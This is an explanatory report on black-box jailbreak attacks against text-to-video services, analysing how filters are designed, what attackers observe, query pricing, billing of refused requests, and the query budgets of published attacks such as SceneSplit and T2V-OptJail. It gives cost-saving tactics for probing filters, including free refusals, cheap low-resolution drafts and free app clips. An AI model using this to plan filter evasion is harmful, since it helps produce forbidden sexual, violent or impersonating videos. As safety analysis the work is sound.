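# Query budgets and surrogate models in black-box attacks on video generation services

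## What happens between a prompt and a finished clip?

A text-to-video model turns a written description, the prompt, into a short video. Companies such as Google (Veo) and Runway (Gen-3) run these models on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API, which lets a customer's program send requests. A video generation service consists of the closed model and the safety filters around it. Anyone can download open-weight models, such as Wan and CogVideoX, and run them without a provider's filters.

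Providers forbid some kinds of video, including sexual material, gore and unauthorised likenesses of real people. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a service to produce such a video. Attackers mostly look for jailbreaks by trial and error, and every trial costs money and takes time. Each trial is a query, which is one prompt submitted to the service, whether the service refuses it or returns a clip. The query budget is the largest number of queries an attacker can make for one harmful intent. Whether a small budget stops an attacker depends on how much they learn from each query and how much of the same knowledge they can get elsewhere with less money and time.

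### The path of one request

A prompt filter checks the text before the service generates anything. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, which blocks a prompt if it contains a word from a fixed list or if its numerical representation lies close to that of a listed word. A prompt that passes goes to the generator, which produces the whole clip before an output filter inspects it. *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical output filter, which samples frames from the clip, runs an image classifier on each, and rejects the entire clip if any sampled frame looks harmful. Otherwise the user gets the video.

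Not every system has had both filters. Miao and colleagues reported that in 2024, Pika checked only prompts, Runway's Gen-2 checked only finished videos, Stable Video Diffusion checked both, and the open model Open-Sora checked neither. An automated judge rated 95.2% of Pika's results on gore prompts unsafe, and none of Gen-2's. Pika's lack of an output filter probably explains part of that gap, though Miao and colleagues also credit Gen-2's training, since its videos contained no blood.

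Later services check both the prompt and the finished clip. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes classifiers that block a prompt before generation, and a second set of controls that inspects the video's frames, a transcript of its audio and a text description of its scenes. One of these controls is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained specifically on its content policies. To test the output stage, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model without refusals. The filters caught between 95.1% (violence and gore) and 99.7% (self-harm) of unsafe material and let through 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless material, depending on the category. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26, 2026 as the end date for the app and September 24 for the API. According to its system card, the company's newer image generator has similar checks, with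 a reasoning model reviewing both the inputs and the finished picture.

Google discloses less. *Veo*, its report on the Veo 2 model, mentions filters on user inputs and generated outputs and "low violation rates across all categories", but doesn't give the rates. Neither company publishes its classifiers, its word lists or the thresholds at which a clip counts as unsafe.

Researchers who want to study filters in detail therefore rebuild them from public parts. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) put a keyword list in front of open-weight generators and a public image classifier behind them, because "no vendor's deployed system is observable". They limit their claims to filters of that type. A checker that looks at eight frames one by one has little in common with a reasoning model that also reads the audio transcript, so an attack that beats the rebuilt filter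 may fail on a service with something closer to OpenAI's design. Tests on a live service avoid this problem, but nobody outside the company can tell which component failed.

### Why a clip takes so much computation

Most current video generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise in a compressed representation of the video. A neural network, guided by the prompt, removes some of the noise at each of dozens of steps until the representation is clean. A decoder then converts it into pixels. Image generators work in much the same way and also take many steps, so the steps alone do not explain why generating video takes so much more computation.

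The network processes all the frames together. It divides the compressed video into small units called tokens, and in the standard design, every token attends to every other token across space and time (*DFSAttn*, 2026). This keeps a face or a moving car consistent from one frame to the next, but doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons.

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, give a formula for the open-weight model Wan 2.1. For T frames of height H and width W, the number of tokens ℓ is

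ℓ = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16).

At a resolution of 1280 × 720, and with T/4 rounded down to a whole number, a single frame has 3,600 tokens and an 81-frame clip, which lasts about five seconds, has 75,600. The clip therefore has 21 times as many tokens and requires 441 times as many comparisons between them. Computation in other parts of the network grows in proportion to the token count, so the clip requires between 21 and 441 times as much computation in total as the single frame. Token counts for other models are in the same range. *Radial Attention* (2025) gives about 115,000 for a five-second HunyuanVideo clip at the same resolution.

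Delavande and colleagues also timed seven open-weight models on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The lightest, AnimateDiff, took 0.68 seconds to make 16 small frames in four steps. The heaviest, the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, took 1,875 seconds, just over half an hour, to make 81 frames in 50 steps. A commercial service may return a clip much sooner by spreading the work over many chips, but the computation still costs money.

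How much of this work the service does depends on where a request fails. If the prompt filter refuses the request, the service skips nearly all of the work, but the output filter blocks a clip only after the work is done.

### What the attacker sees

A black-box attacker sees only what the service returns, not the model's weights, gradients or filter settings. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* explains how to interpret a failed Veo request. An error message about the prompt means that the input triggered a filter. If a developer requests several videos and receives fewer, the output filter has blocked the rest. The response may also include a support code that corresponds to a category of harm, such as violence or hate. Developers need these details to fix their requests, but attackers can see them too.

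The signal is noisy, though. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, a user describes an unremarkable prompt that failed three times in a row. Each time, the job finished without an error but returned only a message about a problem with the audio, and no video. So a block is weak evidence that the clip was harmful, and the attacker cannot check because the service never shows the blocked clip. The service also hides the filter's score, so the attacker cannot tell a prompt that narrowly missed the threshold from one that was far from it.

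In a search-based attack, the attacker submits a prompt, observes the result, revises the prompt and submits again. In the setting that Peng and colleagues assume, a separate language model writes and revises the prompts, guided by whether the service accepted or refused the last attempt, and the loop ends when it succeeds or the budget runs out. A delivered clip gives the attacker more information than acceptance or refusal alone, because another model can score how close the clip came to the goal. The next revision can then start from the best attempt so far.

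At the 95.1% catch rate OpenAI reports for unsafe violent clips, a filter misses about one in twenty. If misses were independent, an attacker whose prompts produced twenty such clips would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that recognises one version of a scene will often recognise the next, and the calculation also leaves out the prompt filter. Still, a catch rate on a fixed set of prompts is a poor measure of how likely an attacker who can keep trying is to succeed. Some studies therefore report ASR@B, the share of harmful intents for which the attack succeeds at least once within the first B queries.

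The generator also adds randomness, because the same prompt gives a different clip each time the starting noise changes. Cao and colleagues found that 32% of the harmful concepts they tested switched between success and failure when only the noise changed. One query shows just one of the clips a prompt can produce, so a single failure does not prove the prompt useless.

### Passing the filter, causing harm, matching the intent

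Papers on jailbreaks do not all define "success" the same way. Suppose a service treats any video of a bursting balloon as harmful and forbids it. A user wants to see a red balloon burst at a birthday party and tries four prompts.

| Prompt | What comes back | Passes the prompt filter? | Is the clip harmful? | Does it show what the user wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A refusal | No | No clip | No clip |
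| B | A red balloon drifts across a room | Yes | No | No |
| C | A blue balloon bursts in an empty garage | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | A red balloon bursts at a birthday party | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A study that counts every prompt that passes the input filter as a success would record three successes out of four. The count would fall to two if the clip must also be harmful, and to one if it must also show the intended scene. The output filter may still block the clips from C and D after the service has made them, in which case the user would receive nothing.

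Published definitions vary in this way. Peng and colleagues count an attack as successful when the prompt gets past the filters and the clip is harmful, even if the clip doesn't match the original intent. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defences, requires that the text pass and that at least one frame cross a risk threshold. Prompt C would qualify under either rule but fail under that of Cao and colleagues, who require the clip to convey the target concept. *TempQ-Jail* (2026) reports the ordinary ASR@B alongside a stricter version, in which the clip must be dangerous, preserve the original intent and stay coherent over time. The same attack will score lower under a stricter definition, so comparing results across papers without accounting for this has almost no value.

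An attacker can learn whether a prompt passes the text check without waiting for a video. To learn whether the clip is harmful and shows what the attacker intended, the attacker needs either a clip from the service or a way to predict its content that uses fewer resources. A model used for such predictions is called a surrogate model.

### The benchmark behind most of the numbers

Most later studies take their test prompts from T2VSafetyBench. The final version, which Miao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, has 5,151 prompts in 14 categories. An earlier version had 4,400 prompts in 12 categories, and some papers, including *T2VShield*, still describe that one. The categories include familiar ones, such as violence and pornography, and three that exist only in video, where frames that look harmless individually form a harmful sequence.

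The benchmark is popular because it gives researchers a list of harmful intents they can sort by category and a scoring method they can copy. Its makers also present it as the first comprehensive safety benchmark for text-to-video models. Testing attacks on the same prompts makes them easier to compare, at least when researchers define success the same way.

Miao and colleagues collected or adapted 2,841 of the prompts from existing datasets and a prompt-sharing website, had GPT-4 write 1,558, and produced the remaining 752 with jailbreak methods designed for image generators. *Two Frames Matter* (2026) also notes these mixed sources. A study that samples from the whole set without sorting it by source will start some of its searches from prompts that another attack has already altered, which makes it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the new method.

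OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each clip automatically. It receives one frame for every second of video, along with the original prompt and a definition of the harm in question. It is told to judge the frames, not the prompt, and to give a score from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counts as unsafe. For a four-second clip at 24 frames per second, GPT-4o receives about four of the 96 frames. Miao and colleagues justify this sampling by saying that the models of the time produced only slow and slight changes between frames. That argument weakens as models become able to generate faster action.

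To check the judge, Miao and colleagues had 60 volunteers watch the full videos, with at least three people rating each one. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the volunteers' averaged 0.775 across the categories. It was highest for public figures, at 0.896, and lowest, at 0.627, for the category in which harm arises only from how elements connect over time. Some results for a single category on one service differed much more. For copyright and trademark prompts on Vidu, the judge rated 71.4% of the results unsafe, while the volunteers rated 23.8% unsafe. The judge is therefore good enough for comparing broad averages, but less reliable for the success rate of one category on one service.

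The benchmark's unsafe rates also depend on both the strength of the filters and the ability of the model. Open-Sora-Plan, an open model that could not detect sexual content, had the lowest average unsafe rate of the nine systems tested, 22.3%, largely because it often failed to generate what the prompt described. Pika, a commercial service, had a rate of 48.6%.

The benchmark's developers tested only a subset of 689 prompts, citing computational costs and the blocking mechanisms of some models. They generated one video per prompt on each system, without any search, which took 6,201 attempts instead of the 46,359 needed for the full set. An attack that used 20 queries on each of these prompts would need 13,780 queries on one service alone.

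## What does one query cost in money, time and account risk?

A ten-second clip at 720p costs about $0.70 on Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, a video model that Google released in November 2026. The 13,780 queries needed for 20 attempts at each benchmark prompt would cost about $9,600. They would cost about $55,000 on the standard version of Veo 3.1, at the price Google listed in August. If each clip took three minutes and the attacker made them one at a time, the full set would take 29 days. An attacker who wants only one harmful video could make 20 queries in an hour, for $14 on Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash or $80 on Veo 3.1.

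These estimates assume that the attacker pays full price for every query. The actual cost depends on whether the service charges for refused queries, how short and low-resolution a clip the attacker can use, and whether the service bans the account.

### What providers charge

Google charges $12 per million output tokens for Omni and counts 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory entry based on Google's pricing page. That comes to $0.0695 per second. Google's announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), puts the price cut at 30%, which is consistent with the $0.10 per second that Google Cloud quoted for the earlier version.

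The Veo prices below come from Google's developer price list as of August 2026. The prices for Kling (Kuaishou) and Vidu (Shengshu) come from *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an October 2026 article in TMTPost on the price war among China's video models. Sora 2 is no longer sold, and OpenAI offers no direct replacement. The table includes it only for comparison, at the last price on OpenAI's *Sora 2* page.

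| Service | Price per second at 720p | Ten seconds | Availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | about $0.07 | $0.70 | On sale since November 5, 2026 | TrustList |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 | $0.50 | On sale in August 2026 | Google |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.10 | $1.00 | On sale in August 2026 | Google |
| Veo 3.1 Standard | $0.40 | $4.00 | On sale in August 2026 | Google |
| Vidu Q4 Preview (API, image to video) | about 0.6 yuan | 6 yuan | Launched October 8, 2026 | TMTPost |
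| Kling (API) | about 0.9 yuan | 9 yuan | On sale in October 2026 | TMTPost |
| Sora 2 | $0.10 | $1.00 | Closed | OpenAI |

At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, ten seconds of video cost about $0.86 on Vidu and $1.29 on Kling. Vidu's API rate for turning an image into a 720p video is nearly seven times its advertised price of 0.09 yuan per second, which is the lowest price in a launch offer.

Ten seconds is only a reference length, and not every service sells ten-second clips. Cost scales with duration, so a four-second Omni clip costs $0.28.

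A $0.70 clip makes up about 98% of the cost of one round of the search, which totals about $0.71. If a language model reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and past results and writes a 500-token revised prompt, that costs about half a cent at Google's August rates for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's embedding model, which turns images into lists of numbers that a program can compare with the intended scene, costs $0.00079 per frame, or less than a cent for ten frames. A single picture from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image costs $0.067 at about 1,000 pixels square, so an attacker can buy ten for the price of one clip.

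### Where prices have moved

Prices have fallen for the cheapest services and mostly held or risen for the most expensive. *Sora 2 Pricing Per Second*, a 2025 buyers' guide, listed Sora 2 at $0.10 per second and the Pro version at $0.30 to $0.50. Sora 2 still cost $0.10 per second when OpenAI closed it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro* page later listed Pro at $0.30, $0.50 and, for the highest resolution, $0.70 per second.

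In Google's August price list, Veo 2 cost $0.35 per second, and the standard versions of Veo 3 and Veo 3.1 both cost $0.40. The lighter Veo 3.1 Fast cost a quarter of the standard price, and Veo 3.1 Lite cost an eighth. Google later cut Omni's price per million video tokens by 31%, from $17.50 to $12, without changing how it counts tokens. Customers still using Omni 1.1 also got the lower rate, because Google began sending their requests to version 1.2 on December 3.

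Chinese providers' prices are moving in different directions, despite talk of a price war. Vidu's API rate of about 0.6 yuan is only slightly below the 0.63 yuan that Shengshu charged for the previous Q3 Pro. ByteDance raised its price by 52% at the same resolution, from 46 yuan per million tokens for Seedance 2.0 to 70 yuan for Seedance 2.5. Kuaishou has promised a cheaper Kling 4.0 Flash but had not announced an API price by mid-October.

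The list price also doesn't reflect improvements in reliability. TMTPost, citing a brokerage's research, reports that up to 90% of Seedance 2.0's clips were usable on the first attempt, compared with an earlier industry average of about 20%. If attempts are independent, that reduces the average number of attempts per usable clip from five to 1.1. At an unchanged price per clip, the cost of a usable one would fall by 78%. The 90% figure is a best case for ordinary work and doesn't measure the effect of safety filters. But attackers also waste money when a prompt passes both filters and the model fails to draw the scene, which happens less often with better models.

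### Who pays when a request fails

Billing for refusals can change the cost of a search more than any of these price changes. Suppose half of an attacker's prompts pass the prompt filter and one in five of the resulting clips passes the output filter, so the service delivers one clip for every ten queries. At $0.70 per clip, the attacker's bill depends on the billing rule as follows.

| The provider charges for | Average cost per query | Cost per delivered clip |
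|---|---|---|
| Every query | $0.70 | $7.00 |
| Every clip it generates, including blocked ones | $0.35 | $3.50 |
| Only the clips it delivers | $0.07 | $0.70 |

If a is the share of prompts that pass the prompt filter, b the share of generated clips that pass the output filter, and c the price of a clip, the average cost per query is c if the provider charges for every query, ac if it charges only for generated clips, and abc if it charges only for delivered clips. The billing rule matters more when the filters are stricter. Under the last rule, the provider bears the computing cost of every clip it blocks.

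Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* states a general rule that the company charges only for requests that return code 200 (success). Customers therefore don't pay for requests that return any other code, such as those in the 400s and 500s, which include server errors on Google's side. Veo returns an error message when its prompt filter refuses a request, so refusals are probably free too, provided the message carries an error code.

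When the output filter blocks some or all of the videos in a Veo job, the general rule does not settle whether Google charges for them, because a success code would apply to the job as a whole rather than to each video.

Even if Google charged for a refused Omni prompt, the cost would be roughly a tenth of a cent, as long as the service refused before generating any video. Text input costs $1.50 per million tokens, so a 200-token prompt costs $0.0003. A written refusal of 100 tokens, at $9 per million, would add $0.0009.

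A refused prompt costs the attacker almost nothing, but when a prompt passes, the service starts generating and the attacker owes money for the clip. An attacker mapping the prompt filter therefore pays mainly for the prompts that pass. If 30 of 100 prompts pass, the refusals cost at most a few cents in total and the 30 clips cost $21 at the ten-second rate.

### Cheaper drafts and free clips

The attacker can reduce that $21 by requesting shorter clips at a lower resolution. Omni accepts durations from 3 to 15 seconds, and TrustList lists a price of $0.023 per second at 360p. A three-second clip at that resolution costs about $0.07, a tenth of the price of ten seconds at 720p, so the 30 clips would cost about $2.

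Google designed this low-resolution mode for ordinary customers. Filmmakers also generate many versions before they settle on one, and AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026) describes drafting at 360p or 720p and then enlarging the finished clip. The discount predates the November price cut. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* listed Omni 1.1 at $0.10 per second for 720p and about $0.03 for 360p.

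A draft does not always predict the result at full size. Three seconds may be too short for the scene the attacker wants, and an output filter may react differently to a small, blurry picture than to a sharp one. Changing a clip's size or length also changes the starting noise, which can turn a success into a failure, so some prompts that work in a draft will need several more attempts at full size. The tenfold saving therefore applies to the early rounds of a search, and the attacker still has to pay for some full clips at the end.

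Batch processing, which gives customers a discount for waiting, helps less. Google's August price list has half-price batch rates for many text and image models, but only standard rates for Omni and no batch rates for Veo. OpenAI did accept Sora jobs in batches. Batches suit a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker who revises each prompt based on the last result has to wait for the batch to return before writing the next one.

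Omni lets a user edit a clip through conversation, for example by asking for different lighting or a new background. Each instruction is a new prompt, so it counts as a query. Google charges for output tokens, so an edit that returns a whole new clip should cost about as much as generating one from scratch.

Google offers no free tier for video through its API, but some clips are free in its apps. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that users without a subscription can try some of the model's features in two of Google's video apps, Flow and Google Vids. The Gemini app initially required an AI Ultra subscription. AiSeek adds that anyone with a Google account can make 15-second clips in Vids at no extra cost. The same clip costs $1.04 through the API.

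The number of free clips per account, not money, limits an attacker who uses one of these apps. Apps are also harder to automate than APIs. Results may not carry over between an app and an API that use the same model, because the provider can filter them differently.

### Waiting time and rate limits

Generation time limits a search even when clips are free. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*, a guide the company has kept online for reference, said one render could take several minutes. Rendering took more time for longer clips, at 1080p, with the Pro model instead of the standard one, and when the service was busy. The program submitted a job, received an ID and checked back until the clip was ready.

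An attacker who waits for each result before revising the prompt can make 1,440/t queries a day if each full round takes t minutes.

| Minutes per round | Queries per day, one at a time | Daily cost at $0.70 per clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | $1,008 |
| 3 | 480 | $336 |
| 5 | 288 | $202 |

Rate limits allow far more than this. OpenAI capped Sora 2 requests at 50, 200 or 375 a minute, depending on the account's usage tier, and the model page listed no daily cap. At 50 requests a minute, the lowest paid tier, an account could in principle have submitted 72,000 prompts a day, which would have cost $72,000 if every prompt had produced a ten-second clip. At 375 a minute, it could have submitted 540,000 prompts, at a cost of $540,000. Almost any attacker would have run out of money long before reaching the limit.

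Refused prompts need no rendering. If refusals are also free, the rate limit becomes the main restriction on how fast an attacker can probe the prompt filter. At 50 requests a minute, 1,000 refused prompts would take 20 minutes.

Between these extremes, an attacker can run several searches at once. With three-minute renders and 50 submissions a minute, about 150 clips would be in progress at any time. This helps an attacker with many harmful intents more than one with a single intent, because each revision depends on the previous result. Twenty rounds of three minutes take an hour however many other jobs are running. Testing five variants per round might reduce the number of rounds, but the attacker then pays for five clips each time.

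According to TrustList, Google doubled the rate limits for paying customers when it released Omni 1.2. The higher limits don't help an attacker who waits for each clip before requesting the next, because such a search sends less than one request a minute.

### What an account is worth

A provider that notices a stream of refused prompts can suspend the account. The attacker's losses then include the time to set up a new account, any unrefunded prepaid balance, and the privileges earned on the old account.

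Those privileges varied on OpenAI's video API. Free accounts had no access. Paying accounts moved up through the usage tiers automatically as their requests and spending increased, so a replacement account would have started with a lower limit. In 2025, according to *Sora 2 Pricing Per Second*, most developers also needed an invitation from OpenAI to use the API. Later, OpenAI still blocked developers by default from uploading reusable characters that looked human, and told those who wanted this feature to contact their account manager or its sales team. An account with that permission would have been harder to replace than one that needed only a payment card.

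If h is the probability that a query leads to suspension and R is the cost of replacing the account, the risk of suspension adds an expected cost of h × R to each query. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one query in 200 led to suspension and a replacement cost $40 in money and time. The risk would add $0.20 to every query, including refused ones. The attacker in the earlier example, who pays only for delivered clips, spends an average of $0.07 per query, so the account risk would be nearly three times the bill.

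The same calculation gives a different result for a free app. If anyone can open a new account in a few minutes, R is small, and even frequent suspensions add little to the cost. If the provider ties each account to a verified identity, R may be larger than the price of hundreds of clips.

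## How many clips does a search need if it checks every result?

Published attacks that check every clip differ widely in how many they need. One averages 5.54 queries per harmful intent, while another allows up to 120. At $0.70 for a ten-second clip, the first costs about $4 per intent on average and the second up to $84. More queries do not reliably raise the success rate, because the result also depends on what the attacker learns from each one.

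### What attacks on image models could afford

The approach comes from attacks on image generators. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search that replaces the words most likely to trigger a filter. A small program chooses the replacements and learns from rewards and penalties. If the service returns an image, the reward depends on how closely the image matches the original prompt. If the filter blocks the request, the program receives a penalty that grows as the search goes on. The search stops when the match is good enough, when progress stalls, or after 60 queries.

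Against DALL·E 2, OpenAI's closed image model at the time, the search averaged 24.49 queries and succeeded 57% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested six filters on the open model Stable Diffusion, where the search averaged from 2.26 queries for a word list to 22.28 for one of the image classifiers. On Stable Diffusion's original filter, the guided search averaged 9.51 queries, compared with 1,094 for brute force.

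These searches were affordable because images are cheap. Google charged $0.067 per image in August. At that price, 24.49 queries cost $1.64 and 1,094 cost $73. The same searches would cost $17 and $766 at $0.70 per clip. Yang and colleagues paid no per-query fee for Stable Diffusion because they ran it on their own graphics cards.

They also tried a version that used a local text model to compare the old and new prompts, and submitted the new one only if the two were similar enough. It needed 2.18 queries on the original filter. Success fell from 100% to 96%, and the images matched the intended content less closely. So most of the queries in the standard version were used to check what the image showed, and an attacker willing to accept a worse match could skip them.

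### Twenty rounds of six clips

*T2V-OptJail* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of search to video. In each round, GPT-4o rewrites the best prompt so far, and the attack creates five slight variants of the rewrite. It scores all six prompts and averages the scores to judge the round. The best prompt then starts the next round.

The score is a loss, so lower is better:

L = 3F + (1 − J) + (1 − S) + 2(1 − V).

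| Term | What it measures | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 if the service blocks the prompt, 0 if not | A submission |
| J | Share of frames that resemble the original harmful prompt | The clip |
| S | Similarity between the new prompt and the original | Only the two texts |
| V | Similarity between a caption of the clip and the original prompt | The clip |

A local model writes the caption for V. Two of the four terms depend on the finished video, so the attacker has to pay for a clip whenever a prompt gets through.

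With 20 rounds of six prompts, the attack submits at most 120 prompts per intent. For the 700 test prompts, that is up to 84,000 queries on one service, or $58,800 at $0.70 each. Liu and colleagues tested three commercial services (Pika, Luma and Kling) and the open model Open-Sora. A full search on all three commercial services would take 252,000 queries and cost $176,400.

They almost certainly used fewer than 120 clips, because blocked prompts produce no clip and the search can end early if the score stops improving. The paper's main text gives the settings but not the number of queries made, so 120 is only an upper limit. The search also continues after the first harmful clip, because it is designed to find the prompt with the lowest loss. An attacker who wanted only one video would stop sooner and pay less.

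Liu and colleagues also ran the attack without the variants. If that version kept the 20 rounds, it needed at most 20 queries per intent. The table gives attack success rates as judged by GPT-4o.

| Target | Benchmark's own prompts | Search without variants (up to 20 queries) | Full search (up to 120 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 1.5 | 47.7% | 51.7% | 55.9% |
| Luma 1.0 | 32.9% | 37.9% | 43.0% |
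| Open-Sora 1.1 with added filters | 55.7% | 61.1% | 67.1% |

The variants account for up to 100 of the 120 queries and raise the success rate by four to six percentage points. On Luma, they add up to 70,000 queries for about 36 more successes out of 700, or nearly $1,400 per additional success. Liu and colleagues found only marginal gains beyond 20 rounds. On Kling, the full search succeeded 37.9% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the benchmark's own prompts.

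Liu and colleagues name the "extra query budget" as a limitation and suggest a free local model or a more efficient search as remedies. Peng and colleagues call such heavy use of video queries infeasible in practice. That seems too strong for a single intent, since $84 is not much money for a determined attacker, but it is a fairer description of the full benchmark.

### Learning more from fewer attempts

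*Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes SceneSplit, an attack that gets much better results with far fewer queries. A language model retells a harmful event as a series of scenes that each look harmless. If the attempt fails but the service returns a clip, a video-understanding model identifies the scene that most influenced the clip, and the language model rewrites only that scene. After five failed attempts, the attack starts again with a new set of scenes. It stops after three rounds, or 15 attempts.

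Lee and colleagues tested SceneSplit with 220 prompts on five commercial services. It succeeded on 84.1% of them on Hailuo, 78.6% on Kling 1.0, 78.2% on Veo 2, 77.2% on Luma Ray2 and 68.6% on Sora 2. On Veo 2 it averaged 5.54 attempts and 323 seconds per prompt. They don't specify whether that average includes failed searches, but it probably does. If so, and if each failed search used all 15 attempts, failures account for 3.3 of the 5.54, and successful searches averaged about 2.9 attempts. The attack would then have made 7.1 attempts per success, at a cost of about $5.

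Part of this efficiency comes from examining the clips. With five attempts on Veo 2, SceneSplit succeeded on 60.9% of prompts when it rewrote the most influential scene and on 54.5% when it rewrote a random one. After a refusal, it has to pick a scene at random because there is no clip to examine.

SceneSplit also keeps a library of strategies that worked. When a new prompt resembles an earlier one, the language model starts from the strategy that succeeded before. With the same limit of 15 attempts, the library raised success on Veo 2 from 69.1% to 78.2% and cut the average number of attempts from 6.22 to 5.54. The library starts empty, and successes on early intents reduce the queries needed for later ones. An attacker with only one intent has no earlier successes to draw on and should expect a success rate closer to 69.1%.

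TFM, the attack in *Two Frames Matter*, is at the other extreme, with no search loop. A language model rewrites the prompt in two fixed steps, and the video generator is expected to fill in parts of the event that the new prompt leaves out. The attack succeeded on 60% of 700 prompts on Hailuo 02, 52% on Pixverse, 49% on Kling 2.1 and 45% on Seedance 1.0 Pro. Without rewriting, 28% to 35% of prompts succeeded. The paper gives no query count, but its success formula implies one clip per prompt. The clips lasted five seconds, so at the Omni rate each would cost $0.35, and testing all 700 prompts on one service would cost $245.

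| Attack | Most queries per intent | Average queries | ASR on commercial services | Most it would cost per intent at $0.70 a clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2V-OptJail | 120 | Not stated | 38–56% | $84 |
| SceneSplit | 15 | 5.54 (Veo 2) | 69–84% | $10.50 |
| TFM | 1 (implied) | 1 (implied) | 45–60% | $0.70 |

The success rates are not directly comparable. TFM's judge uses a generous rule that calls a clip unsafe if any sampled frame is unsafe, while SceneSplit's judge scores the sampled frames as a sequence and requires at least 60 out of 100. SceneSplit's evaluation leaves out copyright and public figures, two categories in which the paper reports that the attack works poorly. It also counts an intent as a success if any of up to 15 attempts works, while T2V-OptJail's evaluation judges only the final prompt. On Kling 1.0, the only target both papers tested, SceneSplit scored 78.6% with at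 most 15 queries and T2V-OptJail scored 37.9% with up to 120. The differences in method could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. *TempQ-Jail* later tested all three attacks under the same query budget.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every query has the same chance p of success and the outcomes are independent. The chance that B queries all fail is (1 − p)^B, so the chance of at least one success is

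ASR@B = 1 − (1 − p)^B.

Let E be the average number of queries until the first success. The attacker always makes one query, which fails with probability 1 − p, and the search then starts again. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If a query costs c on average, the expected total cost is c/p.

| Chance per query | Average queries to first success | Average spend at $0.70 | ASR@20 | Queries for a 95% chance of success |
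|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $1.40 | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 5 | $3.50 | 98.8% | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | $14 | 64.2% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | $70 | 18.2% | 299 |

If each query has a 5% chance of success, a search takes 20 queries on average, but an attacker who budgets for only 20 will fail more than a third of the time. A 95% chance of success requires a budget of about $41, nearly three times the average spend.

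A filter that halves p doubles the expected spend, just as doubling the price per clip does. If the attacker gives up after B queries, the average number of queries is (1 − (1 − p)^B)/p. Dividing this by the chance of success within B queries, 1 − (1 − p)^B, gives 1/p again, so a cap lowers the number of successes without changing the average number of queries per success.

Comparing attacks requires both the query budget and the average number of queries used. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 attacks on language models and reports ASR@B alongside the average number of calls to the target, counting a failed search as B calls. On one small Llama model, TAP, which uses another language model to refine prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while a simpler attack that tries random variations succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the simpler attack reached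 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. For a video attacker who can generate only a few clips, the success rates at small budgets are the relevant ones.

He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's own language model separately from calls to the target. The attack that needed the fewest target calls, 3.9 on average, kept that number low by rewriting its prompts many times before submitting them. That would be a good trade for a video attacker, because a rewrite costs about half a cent and a clip costs $0.70.

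### Why real attempts are not independent

Harmful intents differ in difficulty, so no single p describes a whole benchmark. If half the intents succeed on 40% of queries and the other half never do, the average chance per query is 20%, and the formula predicts 98.8% success within 20 queries. The actual figure would be 50%, and sending more queries could not raise it further.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in data from jailbreaks of language models that can also process images and audio. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance over 159 prompts fell much more slowly on most models, because a few prompts had tiny success rates and needed far more attempts.

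Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They assume that p varies between intents according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N,

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. A small α means that many intents have a success rate close to zero. In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, which makes the average chance per query about 9%. With those values, and a correction that they give for small N, ASR@20 is 52%. The simple formula with the same average gives 85%. At 120 queries the figures are 75% and almost 100%. With α at 0.4, halving the share of intents that still hold out takes 5.7 times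 as many queries.

The results of repeated attempts at the same intent can also be correlated. A fixed text filter always returns the same result for the same prompt. When Yang and colleagues reused prompts that had already worked, all of them passed the text filters again, but only about 70% passed the image-based filters, because the generator made a different picture each time. Resubmitting a prompt therefore wastes a query if a fixed text filter refused it, but may work if the prompt failed at the output stage.

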